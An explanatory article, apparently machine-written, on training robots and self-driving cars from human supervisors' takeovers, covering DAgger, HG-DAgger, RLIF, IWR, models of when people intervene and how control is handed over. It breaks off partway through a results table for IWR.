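# Learning from human takeovers in imitation and reinforcement learning

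## How a robot learns under a supervisor who can take over

Learning from takeovers is a way of training robots and self-driving cars while a human supervisor watches them work. The supervisor lets the machine act, takes control when it nears trouble, steers it back and then hands back control. Many papers call this takeover an intervention. A training algorithm then uses a recording of the episode to change how the machine behaves, so that the supervisor has to step in less often. The subject falls between two older branches of machine learning: imitation learning, in which a system copies a demonstrator, and reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score.

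### One takeover, in four parts

In one example, a learner drives a car around a track while a supervisor watches. The learner is the policy being trained, a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. At first the car stays near the middle of the track. The supervisor might have chosen a slightly different line, but the learner's is good enough, so the supervisor does nothing. When the car drifts towards the edge and the learner's steering doesn't stop it, the supervisor takes the wheel, brings the car back to the middle and returns control to the learner.

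Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, use an episode much like this one to argue that the whole recording is informative, including the parts where no human is steering. The acceptable driving at the start shows what the supervisor will tolerate, although nobody explicitly approved it. The pre-takeover segment, which is the learner's last actions before the takeover, shows what the supervisor won't tolerate. The recording doesn't mark where this segment begins, so the method's designer has to choose its length. The recovery segment runs from when the supervisor takes the wheel to when they let go, and it is the only part that contains human actions. Its data is slightly odd because the first moments pair a good action with a bad position. The return of control shows roughly when the car was back somewhere acceptable.

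### States, actions and rewards on a real car

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) put a learner in control of a two-seat electric Renault Twizy on 250 metres of private road, with a safety driver ready to take over. Their experiment illustrates three basic terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the situation at one moment as the learner receives it, in this case an image from one forward-facing camera plus the car's speed and steering angle. The action is what the learner sends back, a steering angle and a target speed. The reward is a number that scores each step. Kendall and colleagues used forward speed as the reward and ended the episode whenever the safety driver took over, so the total reward was roughly the distance the car covered before a takeover.

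A policy that chased only the next step's reward would simply go fast. The critic supplies the longer view. It is a learned function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates how much reward follows, over the rest of the episode, from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training pushes it towards the equality

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r_{t+1} + \gamma\,(1-d)\,Q(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1})),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the policy, $\gamma$ is a discount factor (0.9 on the Twizy), and $d$ is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. A takeover sets $d$ to 1 and wipes out the future term, so the last action before it earns credit for its own bit of progress and nothing more. The action before that one inherits a low estimate from its successor, and so on backwards, with the effect shrinking by a tenth at each step. The policy meanwhile shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly.

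Each transition (state, action, reward, next state) goes into a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the algorithm repeatedly draws batches to train on. Kendall and colleagues used an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen, so a supervisor's actions can go into the same buffer as the learner's.

The best version drove the whole route without a takeover after 11 training episodes, about 15 minutes. A car that only drove straight ahead needed 11 takeovers. The task was small, with one road and episodes that also ended if the car went above 10 km/h. The safety driver steered back to the middle of the lane only to reset the car, and the algorithm learned nothing from that steering. The driver could also undo an episode that had ended for a reason other than bad driving, typically because somebody else wanted to use the road.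 So a takeover doesn't always mean the learner drove badly, and in this experiment a person had to decide which ones did.

### Why copying drifts off course

Behavioural cloning needs no rewards. A demonstrator performs the task, a computer records the pairs of state and action, and supervised learning fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. Unlike a spam filter, which is trained in much the same way, the policy affects its own later inputs. A steering command, for example, changes the next camera image. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes this as a feedback loop and credits Pomerleau with first observing it, in 1989. The loop causes covariate shift, which means that the states the policy meets when it acts differ from the states it was trained on.

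Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, ran into this problem with a small drone that had to fly between trees. Human pilots steer around a tree early, so most of their recordings show fairly straight flight with trees off to the side. The learner steered less precisely and ended up heading straight for a tree, closer than any pilot had been, and the data contained no example of the hard turn it needed.

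Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy departs from the demonstrator's action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the demonstrator visits. Writing $J$ for total expected cost and $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator's policy, the guarantee is

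$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The bound grows with $T^2$ because the learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, each with probability of about $\epsilon$, and one mistake can affect all the steps after it. The mistake may take the learner somewhere no demonstration covered, where $\epsilon$ no longer applies. In the worst case, it then incurs the full cost on every remaining step, and nearly $T$ steps may remain. With $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the bound allows 10 units of extra cost, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't compound. Some problems reach the quadratic rate, but *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes milder compounding in discrete settings and exponential compounding in continuous control.

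### DAgger: labels where the learner goes

If the trouble is that the data cover the wrong states, the obvious fix is to collect data in the right ones. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The supervisor performs the task, and supervised learning fits a first policy to the recording.
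2. That policy acts. Optionally, the supervisor's choice replaces the policy's at each step with some probability $\beta$, which falls towards zero over the rounds.
3. For every state visited, the supervisor supplies the action that they would have taken there.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and supervised learning fits the next policy to the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the designer keeps whichever policy did best on validation.

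DAgger was originally tested on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. Cloning did not improve with more laps of demonstration, because the laps looked alike and hardly any contained a recovery. DAgger added one lap per round, about 1,000 labelled images, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off.

DAgger's guarantee replaces the square with a linear term:

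$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $u$ is the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the supervisor's policy acts from then on. If the supervisor can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows linearly with $T$. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ may be as large as $T$ and the quadratic growth returns. The error term $\epsilon_N$ also differs in meaning from the $\epsilon$ of the cloning bound. It is the error of the best single policy on the states that the successive learners visited. Some of those states are awkward, so $\epsilon_N$ can be much larger than $\epsilon$.

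The result also requires a strongly convex loss and a number of rounds that grows roughly with $uT$. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that such bounds don't guarantee performance on a finite amount of data. Measurements are consistent with the bound, though, at least in simulation. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that error depended strongly on the horizon under cloning and more weakly under DAgger, and gave recoverability as the likely reason.

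### Labelling without control

Step 3 is easy for a computer program that stands in for the supervisor, but strange for a person. While the learner flew the drone, the pilot moved a joystick that had no effect on the flight. Because pilots couldn't see what their commands would do, they could choose the correct direction but misjudged how hard to turn, usually turning the joystick too far. They also reacted late, since they had to respond to what the learner had just done. Ross and his co-authors added an on-screen line showing roughly where the commanded turn would lead, and let pilots label a replay at a third of normal speed.

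Crashes were still a problem, because DAgger needs labels in every state the learner reaches, and an early policy flies into trees. The experimenters therefore let the pilot take over or force an emergency landing. As a result, the training data covered only the part of the learner's experience that the pilot considered safe, and Ross and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only if some learnable policy can stay within that part.

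Poor labelling can make a learned policy less successful. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) asked ten students to teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more and, separately, labelled 40 of the learner's own attempts from half-speed video, as in DAgger. Policies from pure demonstration succeeded about 60% of the time, and policies from retroactive labels about 40%. When five of the students tried to reproduce their own driving through the labelling interface, their labels correlated with their original commands at 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation.

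This was a pilot study, and bad labels may not explain the whole gap. The learner's attempts also reached states that required reversing or sudden changes of direction, which are harder to learn even with good labels. With simulated, error-free supervisors, Laskey and colleagues found that DAgger beat plain demonstration when the policy was linear but had no advantage with a more flexible model.

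DAgger's optional mixing doesn't solve the human supervisor's problem either. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that when a person's commands take effect only on some time steps, the car feels laggy, and people who feel a lag tend to overcorrect. Switching between two controllers can even make the system unstable when each controller is stable on its own. Raising $\beta$ gives the person more authority, but at $\beta=1$ the method is behavioural cloning again, with its compounding errors.

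### Who decides when control changes hands

A takeover removes this difficulty by letting the supervisor drive properly, with uninterrupted control, for as long as the recovery lasts. What remains is the choice of when. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, write the behaviour of the combined system as

$$\pi'(a\mid s_t,\tau) = g(\tau)\,\pi_h(a\mid\tau) + \bigl(1-g(\tau)\bigr)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t),$$

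where $\pi_h$ is the supervisor's policy, $\pi_\theta$ is the learner's, $\tau$ is the recent history, and $g$ is the gate: the probability that the supervisor is in control. In DAgger the gate is a weighted coin toss. In human-gated learning it is a judgement in the supervisor's head, which Kelly and colleagues formalise as a permitted set of states, with the supervisor in control exactly when the car is outside it.

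Human-gated learning requires someone to watch the robot constantly, which becomes impractical when one person oversees many robots. In robot-gated learning, software requests help instead. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) requests help when a state is novel, meaning that several policies trained on different resamplings of the data predict conflicting actions, or risky, meaning that a critic estimates too low a chance of finishing the task. Novelty alone would miss familiar but delicate moments, such as bringing a fork close to somebody's mouth. The algorithm derives its thresholds from a budget for requests that the user sets. In a study with ten people, each supervising three simulated robots while also doing a concentration task, the method raised the robots' performance by 80% and the people's by 58% over the next best algorithm.

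Spencer and colleagues object that robot-gated systems often demand control inputs at scattered moments, which people handle badly. Hoque and colleagues partly address this by making the test for returning control stricter than the test for requesting help, which lengthens each takeover and reduces the switching. The type of gate also affects what can be inferred when no takeover happens. If a supervisor is watching and leaves the learner alone, that is weak evidence that the state was acceptable to a person, whereas the lack of a help request from the software is evidence only about the software's own estimates.

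### Three uses and two open questions

When a human supervisor decides when to take over, a training method can use the takeover in three ways. It can copy the recovery, as HG-DAgger does by adding the supervisor's actions to the training set, just as DAgger adds its labels. It can use the timing as a label, as Spencer and colleagues do, marking states as acceptable while the supervisor stays out and unacceptable just before the takeover. Or it can penalise what led to the takeover and use reinforcement learning to find behaviour that avoids it. Teegavarapu and colleagues cite RLIF for this use, and the Twizy's reward is similar, since a takeover there cuts off all future reward.

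These uses rely on different assumptions about the supervisor. Copying the supervisor's recoveries assumes they are good enough to copy, and Teegavarapu and colleagues found that real recoveries were often suboptimal. Learning from the timing of takeovers assumes the supervisor steps in at about the same level of danger each time. Treating a takeover as a penalty assumes the robot's mistake came shortly before it. An emergency stop only halts the robot, so it provides no recovery to copy, but the robot can still learn from its timing or treat it as a penalty.

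How many takeovers this requires is still an open question, and it matters because the supervisor's attention is limited. Spencer and colleagues report that a one-tenth-scale car learned to avoid collisions from scratch with about one minute of human control. The car chose among 64 preset manoeuvres and learned a corner and a straight hallway separately, so the figure may not carry over to harder tasks. Kendall and colleagues note that a better learner triggers fewer takeovers and so gets less to train on.

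We also can't tell from a low takeover count what the policy has learned about the limits of safe states. A car that no longer needs takeovers may have a good estimate of where the edge of the track becomes dangerous, or it may have learned only a single path down the middle, with no useful response anywhere else. Telling these apart requires a test that starts the car close to the edge.

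## When and how human supervisors take over

In human-gated learning, the human supervisor decides when to take over, and researchers have to guess how people make that decision. A method that learns from the timing of takeovers must assume something about what triggers them. Researchers also need a model of the decision for experiments, where a program usually replaces the human supervisor because studying real people is slow and expensive. If that program takes over when a person wouldn't, the experiments may favour the wrong method.

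### Models of the gate

The simplest model is a boundary around the permitted set $\mathcal{P}$. Kelly and colleagues write the gate as

$$g(x_t)=\mathbb{1}[x_t\notin\mathcal{P}],$$

which is 1 when the state $x_t$ is outside the set and 0 otherwise. Spencer and colleagues draw the boundary around state-action pairs instead, so the same spot on the track can be fine with the wheel turned one way and unacceptable with it turned the other. In both cases the supervisor may know more than the learner does. A driver who reacts to something outside the camera's view produces a takeover that the learner can't explain from its own inputs.

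A boundary leaves open how the supervisor judges what is acceptable. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, turn the judgement into a comparison between two actions:

$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s)=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi_h(s))>Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi_\theta(s))+\delta\\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

As before, $\pi_h$ is the supervisor's policy and $\pi_\theta$ the learner's. $Q^{\text{ref}}$ is the critic that the supervisor uses to judge actions, and $\delta$ is how much worse the learner's action has to be before the supervisor reacts. The probability $\beta$ (unrelated to DAgger's) is about 0.95, so this simulated supervisor overlooks about one bad action in twenty and takes over at about one acceptable action in twenty. The formula treats the supervisor's ability to judge actions separately from their ability to perform the task. For example, someone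 who is clumsy at inserting a peg may still see that the robot is about to miss, which corresponds to a good $Q^{\text{ref}}$ and a poor $\pi_h$. Luo and colleagues concede that real people may not behave like this simulated supervisor.

One problem is that a person watching a robot arm usually can't see an action before it happens. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, therefore compare the supervisor's action with the one the supervisor expects from the robot:

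$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s,a)=\Phi\bigl(Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a')]-c\bigr).$$

Here $a$ is what the supervisor would do, $\hat\pi$ is their mental model of the robot, $c$ is the effort of taking over, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the supervisor's action is better by 2 units and $c$ is 1, the probability of a takeover is $\Phi(1)$, or about 84%. If awkward controls raise $c$ to 3, it drops to 16%. The stakes affect this probability through $Q$. People are more likely to stop an arm moving quickly towards a glass jar than one moving towards a plastic jar.

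Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model on ten people who supervised a real arm as it fitted an octagonal block through a hole. The takeover rate was 30 to 40%. The model predicted takeovers better than a neural network classifier and better than always guessing that no takeover would happen. Still, $c$ is a tuning constant, not a measurement of effort. The model assumes that supervisors choose actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, so a difference in $Q$ equals a difference in log-probability. The size of those differences varies between tasks. They set $c$ to 3 for a lunar-landing game and to 150 for a simulated button press, and also adjusted the width of the normal distribution. On the real arm they used $c=70$ and a standard deviation of 100. With those values, the chance of a takeover is about 24% even when the supervisor expects the robot to do exactly what they would do.

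None of these formulas includes the recent past. Korkmaz and Bıyık list this as a limitation, since people often wait to see how a mistake develops. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, add up errors over a window of $w$ steps instead. Their supervisor takes over when

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} e(s_i,a_i)>\alpha,$$

where $e$ is the supervisor's private estimate of how bad each step was. One serious error can cross the threshold $\alpha$ immediately, and so can a run of small ones. A distracted supervisor has a higher $\alpha$.

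Teegavarapu and colleagues also look backwards, but they track progress towards the goal:

$$g=\begin{cases}p_1 & \text{if } V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})<m\\ p_0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The value $V^*(s)$ is the discounted reward that an optimal policy would collect starting from state $s$. If the only reward comes from finishing the task, $V^*$ rises as the robot gets closer to finishing. When $V^*$ has risen by less than $m$ over the last $k$ steps, the supervisor takes over with the higher probability $p_1$. A robot that keeps fumbling with an object can trigger this gate even if no single movement looks especially bad.

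### What eight people did

Teegavarapu and colleagues based their gate on a pilot study. Eight people, all familiar with steering robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. The study produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 transitions, roughly 40,000 of them under human control. The participants watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. For each task, the researchers also trained a reference policy with $Q^*$ and $V^*$, which let them score every moment of the recordings.

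The researchers found that participants took over after progress stalled. Measured by $Q^*$, the learner's action was about as close to the best available one at takeovers as at other times, but $V^*$ had levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps. This held for every participant and every task. It counts against any gate that reacts only to the current action, including RLIF's. However, the paper describes participants as intervening when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers briefed them in those words, the instructions partly explain the finding.

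The corrections themselves were suboptimal. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by the ratio

$$\text{Subopt}(s,a)=\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of steps to the goal after action $a$, and $a^*$ is the reference policy's action. They calculated the ratio from $Q^*$, which shrinks by a fixed factor with every remaining step. A perfect action scores 1. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and takeover actions 3.16. In 30% of the recovery segments, the robot ended up further from the goal than it had started. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections.

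The gap between corrections and demonstrations may arise partly because takeovers begin in awkward positions more often than demonstrations do. The gap is also measured by a learned critic, which may undervalue a sound strategy that the reference policy never used. But the critic would have to be very wrong for these recoveries to be as good as expert driving.

In the same states, the finished policy also preferred different actions from the human corrections, and its actions had $Q^*$ values at least as high. Both succeeded about 70 to 80% of the time, so Teegavarapu and colleagues think the learner and the supervisor had found different solutions. For example, a supervisor may keep demonstrating a grasp from the left while the learner is settling on one from the right. Strictly copying the corrections would then teach the learner two incompatible habits, so their algorithm, Q-OIL, uses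 corrections as hints for exploration.

### Does a better gate pick better algorithms?

To turn the finding about progress into a simulated supervisor, Teegavarapu and colleagues searched for the values of $k$ and $m$ that best predicted human takeovers. The best fit was $k=9$ and $m=-0.158$, with $p_1=0.599$ and $p_0=0.377$. The negative $m$ is a little surprising, because it means that value has to fall by more than 0.158 over nine steps to cross the threshold, and a robot that stands still doesn't cross it.

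The progress gate is a weak predictor of individual takeovers, but better than the alternatives tested. On held-out human data, it predicted 61% of takeovers, and 17.5% of its alarms were correct. A gate based on the value of the current action predicted 45%, and 11% of its alarms were correct. Random guessing at the human takeover rate scored 8% on both measures. These figures imply that the progress gate raised an alarm at about 29% of all moments, while people took over at about 8%.

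A simulated supervisor can mispredict individual takeovers and still be useful if it leads researchers to choose the same algorithm as real supervisors would. To test this, researchers had four participants supervise six learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in all, and ranked the algorithms by final success rate. They then repeated the comparison with three simulated supervisors. The progress gate reproduced the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 1.0. Results with the action-value gate instead favoured HG-DAgger, and those with random takeovers favoured a reinforcement learning method called HIL, so a laboratory relying on either could have chosen the wrong algorithm.

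A perfect match among six algorithms would happen by chance once in 720 times if all orders were equally likely, but the result is less secure than that suggests. The main weakness is that the human ranking comes from four people and two tasks, and another four people might have produced a different order. The winning gate also had the advantage of being tuned on human data, and Teegavarapu and colleagues describe no comparable tuning for the action-value gate. In addition, two of the six algorithms are versions of Q-OIL.

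*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) offers some support from a different kind of task, in which people supervised a robot as it explored an area and then explained why they had stepped in. Novices relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping or failing to progress. At least one participant had a rule of giving the robot some time to solve a problem before taking over. Walls, narrow passages and dead ends also prompted takeovers. People's accounts of their own reasons aren't always reliable, but these fit a gate with a memory much better than one applied to each action separately.

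### How strict a supervisor should be

Supervisors differ in how large an error they allow before taking over. Spencer and colleagues tested the effect of this with a simulated driver, which took over whenever it estimated that the cost of the learner's action exceeded a threshold. They varied the threshold from −1 to 1 and compared the learners after 200 time steps. The best results came from the middle of the range. With a very strict supervisor, the learner rarely gets into trouble, so it sees too little variety, and the supervisor does most of the driving, much as in behavioural cloning. A very lenient supervisor hardly ever takes over, which leaves the learner with neither corrections nor demonstrations.

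*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) made a related comparison with a real person and a simulated car. Its method, HACO, reached a test success rate of 0.83 when the supervisor took over often and briefly, but only 0.397 when the supervisor took over rarely and drove for longer each time. The number of safety violations per test episode barely changed, at 0.79 and 0.87, so the second learner wasn't much more dangerous, but it mostly failed to reach its destination.

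The difference in success is large, but the evidence for it is weak. The experiment with rare takeovers ran only once, with one human subject, whereas the 0.83 is an average over three runs. It also changed both the frequency and the length of takeovers. Part of the effect may be specific to HACO, which penalizes the learner only at the first step of each takeover. Fewer takeovers therefore mean fewer penalties to learn from, however long the person drives. The success rate of a method that copies recoveries might fall much less.

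Together, the two experiments are a reason to avoid a very lenient supervisor. Only Spencer and colleagues tested whether a supervisor can be too strict, and they did so with a program as the supervisor. Their best threshold can't be translated directly into instructions for a person, because people can't set their tolerance to an exact number such as 0.5.

People's tolerance may also drift during training. Zhu and colleagues expect supervisors to trust the learner more as it improves, and so to wait longer. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) report nearly the opposite from their earlier study, where people tended to intervene earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. Drift in either direction is a problem for a method that assumes a fixed threshold, because a supervisor would accept a state one week and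 not the next.

### Late and inconsistent takeovers

A takeover can be late just because people need time to react. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017), people controlling a robot arm through muscle signals took about 660 milliseconds to respond. A car at 50 km/h travels about nine metres in that time. Kelly and colleagues warn against using human-gated learning where people can't quickly recognise danger and react to it.

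The delay makes it harder to tell which action was the mistake. Li, Peng and Zhou point out that the learner may already be correcting its mistake when the supervisor takes over, in which case a penalty at that moment falls on a good action. How much this matters depends on the system. Spencer and colleagues used a small car that planned 15 steps ahead, or about three metres, and they treated the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. They considered this planning horizon more important than reaction time because the horizon was usually much longer.

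Longer delays have other causes. While collecting data from human supervisors, Zhu and colleagues saw people fail to react in time or watch a slow mistake unfold in the hope that the robot would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. Late takeovers made learning less effective overall in these experiments, although in principle they could make a policy more robust by adding unusual states to the data. In an example Zhu and colleagues give, a robot veers off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor steps in just before the crash, the learner sees how to avoid a tree but not how to stay on the path.

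Inconsistent takeovers are harder to correct for than late ones, because a designer can allow for a supervisor who always takes over one second after the error. To study inconsistency, Spencer and colleagues used a car-racing game with a neural network as the supervisor. The network often gave very different scores to states that looked alike, so some bad states were labeled good and some good ones bad. The two methods that learned from takeovers, HG-DAgger and Spencer's own, improved faster than DAgger at first but then plateaued. Because the labels contradicted each other, several different solutions fit the data about equally well, and the outcome depended heavily on how training began. Spencer and colleagues suggest that a novice human would have a similar effect, though they didn't test one.

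Random takeovers are the extreme case of inconsistency. Luo and colleagues tested their effect by training a simulated two-legged walker under RLIF, which penalises whatever led to a takeover. When the supervisor was highly skilled, timing hardly mattered, and the learner scored 109 with value-based takeovers and 107 with random ones. With a supervisor that scored only about 20 itself, the learner reached 103 with value-based takeovers and 19 with random ones. Poor timing therefore did the most damage when the supervisor's recoveries were also poor. Luo and colleagues also found that results got worse as $Q^{\text{ref}}$ became less accurate, so a supervisor who performs the task poorly needs to judge it accurately.

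### The moment control changes hands

A handover can be simple in a car. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the driver took control by turning the steering wheel and returned it by pressing a button. Handovers are harder to design for robot arms, because the person's hand and the robot's gripper are rarely in matching positions when the takeover begins.

Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, gave the operator a virtual-reality controller with a trigger, which the operator presses to take control and releases to hand it back. The controller transmits velocities, so the robot doesn't move when the operator's hand is still, wherever the hand is. The system also keeps a rolling record of recent observations and saves it with each recovery segment, so the data include the lead-up to the takeover. On a rice-scooping task,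 a policy trained on 20 full demonstrations and 40 takeovers moved an average of 49 grams in 45 seconds. A policy trained on 60 full demonstrations moved an average of 41 grams, although its training data had taken nearly twice as long to record. Each average comes from ten trials, whose results varied fairly widely.

Teegavarapu and colleagues solved the mismatch mechanically on a two-armed robot. The supervisor's control arms copy the robot's movements while the policy is acting, so they are already in the right position when the supervisor grabs them.

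Takeovers are hardest with robot hands that have many joints. In an ordinary glove-controlled system, the robot hand copies the absolute pose of the operator's hand. If the robot is gripping a drill and the operator's hand is relaxed at the takeover, the robot hand abruptly opens to match and drops the drill. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, call this abrupt change a gesture jump, and it can make a takeover cause a failure instead of preventing one.

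Their fix is to copy only how the operator's fingers move after the takeover begins, at time $t_0$. For each finger $i$, let $v_i$ be the vector from wrist to fingertip, and let $q_t$ be the robot hand's joint positions. The software chooses $q_t$ so that the two changes

$$v_i^{\text{rob}}(q_t)-v_i^{\text{rob}}(q_{t_0}) \quad\text{and}\quad v_i^{\text{hum}}(t)-v_i^{\text{hum}}(t_0)$$

are as close as possible. At $t_0$ both are zero, so the robot keeps its grip until the operator moves. Further terms help the fingers pinch small objects, keep them from colliding and discourage sudden joint movements. The arms use a similar principle: the operator's wrist movements add a temporary velocity to the policy's command, which fades when the wrist is still.

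Li and colleagues tested the fix on two robot arms with 21-joint hands, running 30 takeovers per method on each of two tasks. The average jump in the hand command fell by 99.8% (from 0.0438 to 0.000068) when the robot was holding a bread clip, and by about 99% (from 0.0275 to 0.000265) when it was holding a drill. Direct switching often made the robot drop the tool or release the drill's trigger, but with the new method it kept a stable grasp in nearly every trial.

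To test how well operators could work after a handover, Li and colleagues also ran trials that began with the operator already in control. Two operators picked up and placed small parts, with ten trials per method. Grasps failed eight times with ordinary glove control and once with the new method, and the average time fell from 52.9 to 42.8 seconds. Ordinary control was better for operating the drill's trigger, succeeding in ten out of ten trials, compared with eight for the new method. The operators had no touch feedback and needed time to get used to the new finger mapping.

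The same system has a copilot mode, in which the robot carries out a blend of the policy's command and the human's correction. Li and colleagues trained policies with an hour of extra data from either copilot corrections or full takeovers, and tested each policy ten times on three long two-handed tasks. The copilot data generally gave better results, which they attribute to its staying closer to what the policy already does. But because the gate now weights the two commands instead of choosing between them, the recorded action isn't what the supervisor would have done alone.

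## Copying the supervisor's recoveries

The most direct way to use a takeover is to treat the recovery as another demonstration. HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues designed for human supervisors, keeps DAgger's rounds and changes only how data is collected in each one. It starts from a policy cloned from the supervisor's demonstrations. In each round, the software records observation-action pairs only while the supervisor has control. After a set number of runs, it adds the new pairs to the earlier data and retrains the policy, as in DAgger.

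With the gate $g$ as before, the robot in round $i$ follows

$$\pi_i(x_t)=g(x_t)\,\pi_H(x_t)+\bigl(1-g(x_t)\bigr)\,\pi_{N_i}(o_t),$$

where $\pi_H$ is the supervisor and $\pi_{N_i}$ is that round's learner (the "novice"). The supervisor acts on the full state $x_t$, but the learner has only its observation $o_t$. The round's new data are

$$\mathcal{D}_i=\{(o_t,\pi_H(x_t)) : g(x_t)=1\}.$$

The supervisor labels fewer states than in DAgger, but always has real control of the robot while labeling. The first demonstrations show the learner the normal route through the task, and the recoveries show it how to get back to that route. The software also logs the learner's uncertainty at each takeover, which is later used to set a threshold for risky states.

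### Weaving between parked cars

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane, one-way road with parked cars about 30 metres apart, each in a randomly chosen lane. The learner had to weave between them without leaving the road. It received seven numbers, including its speed, its heading and the distance to the next parked car in each lane, and chose a steering angle and a speed.

Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 steps of human driving. Each then had five rounds of 2,000 more human-labelled steps, although HG-DAgger's last round was shorter because the learner rarely needed help by then. On eight simulated test layouts, HG-DAgger's collision and road-departure rates fell faster and more steadily than those of the other two.

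DAgger became erratic in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the lag people feel under mixed control had begun to degrade the driver's labels. The settings make this plausible, because DAgger gave the human control of each step with probability 0.85 in the first round and about 0.44 in the fifth. If the draws were independent, the chance that control switched from one step to the next rose from about 26% to 49%.

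The learning curves compare the methods at equal numbers of labels, which somewhat favors HG-DAgger because the curves don't count the time a supervisor spends watching. A supervisor has to watch for longer to produce 2,000 steps of recovery than to label 2,000 consecutive steps.

The second test used a real car on a road with simulated obstacles. One person drove with an auxiliary wheel and pedals while a safety driver monitored the vehicle. On five test layouts, HG-DAgger's policy had no collisions and no road departures. DAgger's had one of each, and the cloned policy had one collision and six road departures. The distribution of HG-DAgger's steering angles was 21% closer to the human's than DAgger's was.

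Kelly and colleagues warn that these data are too few for statistical significance and justify only further testing of the method. The published rates imply that the cloned policy and the DAgger policy each drove about a kilometre. If HG-DAgger's true collision rate were also one per kilometre, it would still drive a kilometre without a collision about 37% of the time. The difference between six road departures and none is less likely to be due to chance, but several of the six could have had the same cause.

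### Why a few recoveries get lost

Behavioural cloning minimises the average error over all recorded steps, so a small set of recoveries has little influence. Suppose the data contain 10,000 demonstration steps and 200 recovery steps, and the policy's average error is the same on both. The recoveries then account for 200/10,200 of the loss, or about 2%. A change that halved the error on the recoveries would increase the loss if it raised the error on the demonstrations by slightly more than 1%. That change would still be worth making, because the recoveries come from situations where the robot was about to fail.

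Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, proposed Intervention Weighted Regression, or IWR, to correct this. Each recovery step gets the weight

$$\alpha=\frac{|\mathcal{D}_R|}{|\mathcal{D}_I|},$$

where $\mathcal{D}_I$ contains the recovery steps and $\mathcal{D}_R$ everything else. In the example, $\alpha$ is 10,000/200 = 50, and the recoveries' share of the loss rises from 2% to 50%. Training will now accept a 50% rise in the demonstration error in exchange for halving the recovery error. In practice, the software draws equally many steps from the two sets for each training batch, which amounts to minimising

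$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}_I}\|\pi_\theta(s)-a\|^2+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}_R}\|\pi_\theta(s)-a\|^2.$$

The set $\mathcal{D}_R$ includes the learner's own actions, which HG-DAgger discards. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that without them, retraining can change the policy so much that it starts making different mistakes, in places the recoveries don't cover. Spencer and colleagues give a counterexample to HG-DAgger that also depends on what it leaves out. Mandlekar and colleagues justify the extra weight on recoveries by pointing to what they call bottlenecks, such as pushing a pod into a coffee machine, where only a precise sequence of movements works. People tend to take over as the robot enters a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through, so the recoveries show both where the bottleneck is and how to get past it.

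In tests of IWR, people supervised a simulated arm over the internet, using a smartphone as the controller, as it either threaded a rod through a ring or loaded a coffee machine. Each operator began with 30 demonstrations and then supervised three rounds, each lasting until the recoveries contained about a third as many steps as the original demonstrations.

| Training method | Threading, one operator | Coffee machine, three operators |
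|---|---|---|
| First policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| As many new demonstration steps | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
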